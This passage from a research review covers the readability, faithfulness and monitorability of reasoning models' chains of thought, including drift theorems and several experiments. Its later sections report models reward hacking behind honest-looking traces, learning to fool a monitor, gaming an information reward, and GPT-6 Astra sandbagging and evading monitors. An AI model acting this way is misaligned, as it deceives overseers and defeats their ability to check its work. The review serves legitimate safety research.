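Xiaomi used the same kind of anchor in a later model, MiMo-V2.5. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes including a frozen copy of the student among that model's teachers to limit drift on prompts where the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs. KL anchoring thus remains in use, but only on prompts where the developer wants to preserve the starting model's behavior.

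### What a student can take from a teacher

Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL divergence "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher would probably have written the same text. Training without a reward model leaves the student no reward errors to exploit, but it doesn't protect against the teacher's own faults. If a mathematics specialist mixes languages in a fifth of its correct traces, a student that matches it perfectly will do the same. A merged model could reason clearly about law but confusingly about programming, depending on how each specialist was trained.

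A stronger teacher that doesn't share the student's origin may not solve the problem. *MOPD* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B that replaced the usual mathematics teacher, a specialist with the same origin as the student, with the stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B. On the two benchmarks that changed most, the student's scores fell from 51.5 to 45.6 and from 65.3 to 51.6. With a loss based on the teacher's most likely tokens, training collapsed around step 18 and both scores ended below 1. The same loss had worked well with the specialist, so the mismatch between teacher and student seems to have been the cause.

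Teachers of a different size did work in Alibaba's experiments, where the student had first trained on teachers' responses. This agrees with Thinking Machines Lab's point that SFT can introduce tokens the student would hardly ever write, while reverse-KL distillation mainly chooses among things the student already writes. A cold start can therefore be as useful before distillation as before reinforcement learning.

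Distillation can spread a readable style only if a teacher already has one. R1's style came from human annotators and from DeepSeek-V3's rewriting, and Qwen3's came partly from a filter on QwQ-32B's traces. When Zhipu trained GLM-5 on general requests, it used responses written by human experts as examples of style, because optimising on model-written text alone tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose. Those examples shaped GLM-5's responses to users. A chain of thought would need its own readable examples, filters or rewards before distillation could pass on a readable style.

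## Whether restored readability lasts

A cold start, a filter or a good teacher can make a model's reasoning traces readable, but most pipelines then continue with more reinforcement learning. The finished model's traces may therefore be less readable than those of the checkpoint its developers cleaned up. Developers also read traces to learn what determined the answer, and a readable trace may not show that.

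### Unreadable traces in finished models

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested reasoning models including R1-Zero, R1, QwQ and several models distilled from R1. For R1, Jose sampled three responses to each of the first 100 GPQA Diamond questions, with the answer options removed to make the questions harder. GPT-4o scored each trace for illegibility, with higher scores for less readable text. R1 averaged 4.30, and 29.4% of its traces scored above 7. Many of those had broken down into strings of unrelated words. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, QwQ 3.78 and the distilled models about 3.3.

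Taken at face value, these scores would mean that all the stages DeepSeek added after R1-Zero improved readability by only 0.29 points. Jose also removed the unreadable passages from traces, and performance fell considerably. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that text can be useful to the model even when it is nonsense to people.

The result for R1 did not replicate when the blogger nostalgebraist re-ran Jose's code with a different host, as described in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Jose had used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that host open models, and all the R1 requests had gone to a host called Targon. With Novita as the host, R1's average score fell to about 2.3 and no trace scored above 5. Both hosts seem to have compressed R1's weights to 8 bits, so compression alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

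Novita's R1 was also more accurate, getting 28.8% of answers wrong compared with 40.3% for Targon's. On the questions where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more, Novita's R1 got 48% wrong and Targon's got 78% wrong. Targon's server was probably misconfigured, but nostalgebraist could not check either host against DeepSeek's own service, which no longer offered R1.

Jose replied that the re-run was convincing and that GPT-4o had also given inflated scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Jose still thinks that models get some use from unreadable text, which could help them even if clearer reasoning would help more. But when Jose drew 100 samples for each of 100 questions, readability and correctness showed very little overall correlation. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post on LessWrong, also reports difficulty reproducing unreadable reasoning in open models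 and limits on how well AI judges can detect it.

R1 therefore seems mostly readable when its host runs it properly. The re-run did not include R1-Zero, so how much more readable R1 is than R1-Zero is still unknown.

OpenAI's models provide better examples of unreadable reasoning. According to nostalgebraist, traces from o3 on GPQA typically begin in an odd but legible style and soon become incoherent. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's internal reasoning from an evaluation by the research organisation METR. It contains fragments such as "Ear illusions" and "But forging above". They also give a milder example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", meaning that only owners can merge. OpenAI has not published its full training recipes, so outsiders can't tell whether o3 and GPT-5 started from readable examples and later drifted.

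### What the drift theorems say

Sullivan and Koller give a formal account of how reinforcement learning could make traces less readable. Let $P(z,y\,|\,x)$ be the probability that a person given prompt $x$ would write trace $z$ and answer $y$, and let $\pi(z,y\,|\,x)$ be the model's probability of doing so. Language drift is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,x)\big)\right].$$

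This is the forward direction, so drift is large when the model rarely writes what people would write. Nobody can compute $P$, but the proofs only require that it exists and stays fixed. It is unclear whether R1-Zero's language mixing counts as drift under this definition because, as Sullivan and Koller point out, bilingual people mix languages too.

Their first theorem is that RLVR permits unlimited drift. They define an RLVR run as any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls. To construct one with unlimited drift, they take the trace that people would be least likely to write for each prompt, attach the correct answer, and move more and more of the model's probability onto that pair. The expected reward doesn't fall, because a correct answer gets a reward of 1 regardless of the trace before it. When this pair makes up about 99% of the output, every other response has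 about a hundredth of its original probability, and drift has risen by roughly log 100, or 4.6 nats. At 99.9% the rise is 6.9 nats, and drift can keep growing without limit.

The proof shows that such a sequence exists, but GRPO would be very unlikely to follow it, because a model that starts out writing like a person would almost never sample the trace that people are least likely to write.

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model would only partly restore a limit on drift. At the exact optimum for a pass/fail reward, no response is less probable than under the reference by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so drift can exceed the reference model's by at most $1/\beta$. If training stops short of the optimum, there is no limit. For example, a model could almost entirely stop writing some kind of wrong trace that people do write. This would raise its reward and add little to the reverse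 KL penalty, but drift would keep growing as the probability of those traces approached zero.

The second theorem is that drift from human language does have a limit under SFT. An SFT run here means any sequence of models whose loss on a fixed data distribution never rises, so the model never ends up further from the data, in KL divergence, than it began. The data are also a fixed distance from human language, and together these distances limit the drift.

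However, the limit can be too high to be useful, because it grows with the largest ratio between how often people write a response and how often that response appears in the dataset. If people write even one trace 1,000 times as often as it appears in the dataset, the proven limit is at least 999 nats. Filtering makes such ratios likely because it removes traces that people do write, such as rambling or mixed-language ones.

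The second theorem's SFT limit also does not cover later reinforcement learning, so it applies to DeepSeek's Dev1 and Dev3 but not to the finished R1. The first theorem applies to any starting model, including one that has just trained on readable traces. DeepSeek saw readability decline when it trained a distilled model without the language reward. In theory, adding that reward would not restore a limit, because the model could still drift towards the least likely trace written entirely in the right language.

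The first theorem does not apply to pipelines that end with on-policy distillation, such as GLM-5's, because their last stage scores every token of the trace. However, a student can still copy its teachers' drift.

### Whether readability must cost reward

The third theorem is that capping drift also caps the expected reward. The best policy for a pass/fail reward always gives the correct answer. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a policy that never does has infinite drift. Mixing a little of this perfect policy into the highest-scoring model allowed under some cap raises the score. The mixture must therefore exceed the cap, because otherwise the original model would not have been the highest-scoring one allowed.

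In this proof, the drift can come entirely from changes in the answers, while the reasoning text stays the same. Sullivan and Koller still call this language drift, because a trace's meaning has in a sense changed if it now leads to a different answer.

A cap on drift can also reduce accuracy very little. Suppose people answer a question wrongly 1% of the time, whatever trace they write, and a model writes the same traces in the same proportions but answers wrongly only once in a million attempts. The model's drift is about 0.08 nats. A cap at that level would satisfy the theorem and lose about one correct answer in a million.

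Limiting drift could lower reward much more on problems that people rarely solve, though an argument that few people find can still be readable. Sullivan and Koller plan to test whether limiting drift lowers reward but have not yet done so. As supporting evidence, they cite DeepSeek's language reward, which lowered the model's coding accuracy only slightly.

### Experiments on school mathematics

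Sullivan and Koller tested whether reinforcement learning produces less readable traces than SFT. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, using either DAPO's version of GRPO or SFT on the dataset's worked solutions, with five random seeds for each model and method, for 30 runs in total. GSM8K is easy for large models, but two of these base models could solve hardly any of it, so it served as a stand-in for a task new to the model.

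The readability test cut each trace off at ten points, from the start to nine-tenths of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models read each partial trace without seeing the question and guessed the final answer. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The design draws on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), which studies how well weaker models can follow stronger ones.

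Each readability figure below is the area between the two methods' curves. A negative number means readers guessed the answer less often from the traces of the models trained with reinforcement learning. The last column compares checkpoints with similar accuracy.

| Base model | Accuracy before training | After RL | After SFT | Readability, RL minus SFT | Same, at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
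| Llama 3.2, 1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Qwen's low starting score understates how often it could already answer correctly. After answering, all the base models went on to invent and answer further questions, and the scoring program took the last answer it found. Qwen's first answer was correct in another 41% of cases, so about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. The corresponding figures for Llama and Gemma were only 6% and 2%, so they had much more to learn from reinforcement learning.

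Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. If a model can already do a task, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behaviour more common, which fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing one model, Qwen, with two others, Llama and Gemma, which also differ from Qwen in size and pretraining data.

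Sullivan and Koller also tested whether a model's traces were still readable to other models with the same training, by having models trained the same way from other seeds read them. For Llama and Gemma, reinforcement learning again did worse than SFT (−0.17 and −0.09), which suggests that each run had developed its own habits. A monitor trained on the same tasks might therefore struggle to follow the model it monitors. For Qwen, however, reinforcement learning did better (+0.56).

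The readability test measures how early and how easily a reader can predict the answer, which is not quite the same as how clear the text is. A trace whose first half restates the question would score badly even in perfect English. Some of the Llama model's published traces begin this way, such as by restating that there are eight customers on Tuesday and that three of them bought one DVD each.

Other traces do misuse language. On a question about someone with two fewer jewels than a friend who has 25, the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning wrote "2 - 25 = 23". In another trace it called the price of grooming a dog "the total cost of the dog". Both answers were correct, and a person could still work out what the model meant. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that nothing in their experiments was as unreadable as the worst text from the largest models.

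The comparison also favors SFT, because the SFT models learned directly from human-written solutions, while the others had only two worked examples in the prompt. R1's pipeline follows SFT with reinforcement learning, but none of the 30 runs did.

### Reinforcement learning on models that already reason readably

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a report from an autumn 2025 research mentorship programme, comes closer to R1's order of training. The team used GRPO to train models on mathematics, starting from 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by SFT. They tried to make the reasoning unreadable by varying the training settings, including the KL coefficient, which they varied from −0.1 to 0.1. A negative coefficient rewards the model for diverging from its reference model.

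Raising the sampling temperature had the largest effect on readability. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for varied token choices, several runs on GSM8K kept or improved accuracy while the traces filled with stray symbols, code fragments and words from many languages. Little or none of this appeared at 1.3 or without the bonus. In a longer run on a more varied set of about 64,000 problems, nonsense appeared even without the bonus, and it persisted when the trained model was sampled at the normal temperature of 1.0.

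The reasoning that led to the answer remained readable between the stretches of nonsense. The team found no sign that the nonsense helped, and these small models had learned to ignore it.

With a negative KL coefficient, the models often solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation. The punctuation earned the reward for diverging without affecting the answer. The team's charts for the KL experiments cover accuracy and how often the model used the word "determine", so they do not show whether a positive penalty kept traces readable.

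The same odd words, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different random seeds, whereas Sullivan and Koller's runs seemed to drift in different directions. All the runs here began from the same fine-tuned model, which may have made certain tokens more likely. The temperature settings were also unusual, since DeepSeek trained R1 at 1.0 and 0.7. The experiments show that a readable start does not guarantee readable traces later, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce the same nonsense.

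### Readable traces that leave out the reasoning

A readable trace may not be faithful, meaning that it may not show how the model actually reached its answer. In one of the same team's experiments, training rewarded the model for staying near a budget of 50 tokens, and the model learned to write short, clear sentences. One trace stated that the runners' speeds and the difference in their times were known, and that the result was 14 metres. The trace is easy to read, but it contains no calculation, and the answer was wrong.

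A trace can also contain a full argument that did not determine the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes gave the same answer, Yes or No, to both questions, with a coherent-looking argument each time. At least one answer must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that a leaning towards Yes or No influenced the answers without appearing in the arguments. Earlier research had found unfaithful reasoning when prompts contained a deliberate bias, but these questions contained none.

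In DeepSeek's cold start, DeepSeek-V3 polished R1-Zero's traces before the base model learned from them. A polished trace describes R1-Zero's reasoning, and the polishing could have removed whatever led to the answer. The trained model writes its own traces before answering, so its answers may well depend on them, but checks for correctness and readable format do not test whether they do.

Sullivan and Koller tested how much a model's answer depends on its trace by replacing the trace with one written for a different question and measuring how much less likely the model became to give its original answer. That answer's probability fell by about 0.6 on average for the Llama models trained by reinforcement learning, 0.4 for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen. The Llama traces were harder to read than those from SFT, but the answers still depended heavily on them.

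Reinforcement learning does not always make traces less informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines reports that monitorability, which it defines as how faithfully and informatively a trace reflects the model's internal computation, can improve early in RLVR. It finds that the improvement depends strongly on the training data, especially on their variety and whether they include instruction-following tasks. It links the gains to the model settling on a narrower set of responses. Very hard training tasks produced hardly any gain, which fits Sullivan and Koller's view that the trouble begins when existing behaviour is not enough.

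### Rewarding informative traces

Developers could instead reward a model directly for writing traces that reveal what it is about to do. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, consider a monitor that reads the prompt and the trace and predicts some attribute of the output, such as whether the code cheats on its tests. Let $\delta$ be the gain in accuracy over a monitor that sees only the prompt, when both monitors are ideal. They prove that

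$$\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\,|\,X)},$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the trace and $Y$ the attribute. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the trace reveals about the attribute beyond what the prompt already does. If it is 0.02 nats, reading the trace can improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. If it is zero, reading the trace can't help, however clear the text is.

Training on this quantity would require a label for every kind of behaviour that developers want to monitor. Anwar and colleagues therefore reward information about the output as a whole. GRPO already samples a group of 16 responses to each prompt, and for each output $o$ they compute

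$$\hat I=\log\pi(o\,|\,z,x)-\log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o\,|\,z_k,x),$$

where $z$ is the trace that came before that output and the $z_k$ are all the traces in the group. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other 15. The average is 0.14 and the estimate is 1.72 nats. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after every trace, the estimate is zero. The method then divides by the output's length, rescales the result and caps it before adding it to the task reward.

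Anwar and colleagues tested this on 7-billion-parameter models in three settings where a model can earn the reward by cheating. In a programming task (MBPP), code earns the reward if it passes two visible tests, even if it fails a hidden third. In a mathematics task (BigMath), the checker accepts any negative number as well as the correct answer. In a formalisation task (Lean4), the model translates theorems into a formal language, and any statement that compiles earns the reward, even a meaningless one.

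In the mathematics and formalisation tasks, training on the task reward alone made the traces misleading. The model wrote reasoning that looked genuine, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the flaw. A KL penalty would have done little to prevent this, because open and disguised cheats earn the same reward, so the optimal policy under the penalty produces them in the same ratio as the reference model.

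Anwar and colleagues then added a reward for traces that a monitor judged honest, which made the problem worse in all three settings. On the programming task, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. When they also added the reward for informative traces, the programming model gradually stopped cheating, the mathematics model never cheated, and the formalisation model cheated less but did not stop.

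An AI judge scored the final models' traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and from 0 to 4 for coverage, which is how completely a trace sets out the reasoning behind the answer.

| Task | Rewards used in training | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Task only | 4.00 | 0.81 |
| Programming | Task and monitor | 4.00 | 1.67 |
| Programming | Task, monitor and information | 3.99 | 2.60 |
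| Mathematics | Task only | 3.97 | 2.13 |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor | 3.95 | 3.27 |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor and information | 3.95 | 3.33 |
| Formalisation | Task only | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| Formalisation | Task and monitor | 4.00 | 0.97 |
| Formalisation | Task, monitor and information | 4.00 | 2.47 |

Legibility is almost perfect in every row, including those where the model cheated while its reasoning looked honest. A filter for readable text would probably have accepted nearly all of these traces. Coverage is also an unreliable warning. On the mathematics task, adding the monitor's reward raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 while the monitor became less accurate, so the model seems to have written fuller but more misleading traces.

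The model in training supplies the probabilities for the information reward, so it could earn the full reward with a private code that only it can decode. Anwar and colleagues did not generally find such codes, but accept that they are possible in theory. They also prove that using the model as its own monitor removes the problem of interpreting its traces, but the monitor could still misjudge the behaviour, and developers would have to trust the model they are checking.

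A model could also raise the reward by copying its answer into the trace. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA, in some runs with a prompt that described the reward. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of traces contained the answer at least twice. With a prompt explaining that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, 55.1% did, and the information estimate was about a quarter higher. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of traces. The team considers the overall effect small, but the increase in copying suggests that the reward is easier to exploit when the prompt describes it.

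### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that monitorability had fallen in its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and sometimes went unnoticed during sabotage tasks.

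Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and says it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. The company infers that Astra's ability to evade monitors may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Shorter chains of thought probably do not explain the fall in Astra's monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which compares frontier models, finds that longer chains are typically easier to monitor, so a model that wrote less would tend to score lower. But Astra's model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability for Astra than for Sol "across most output token lengths".

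Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. OpenAI's earlier post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described a lack of such control as reassuring, because a model that can't choose what its reasoning reveals will find it hard to hide anything. If the reported figures are right, a model could write readable traces and still leave out what a monitor needs.

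OpenAI's overview does not identify which part of Astra's development caused the change. Forkast attributes less legible traces to recurrent depth, which the overview does not mention. In this architecture, a model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. If Astra works that way, more of its reasoning could happen without appearing as text. Cold-start examples, language rewards and KL penalties all act on the tokens a model writes, so they could not make that reasoning readable.
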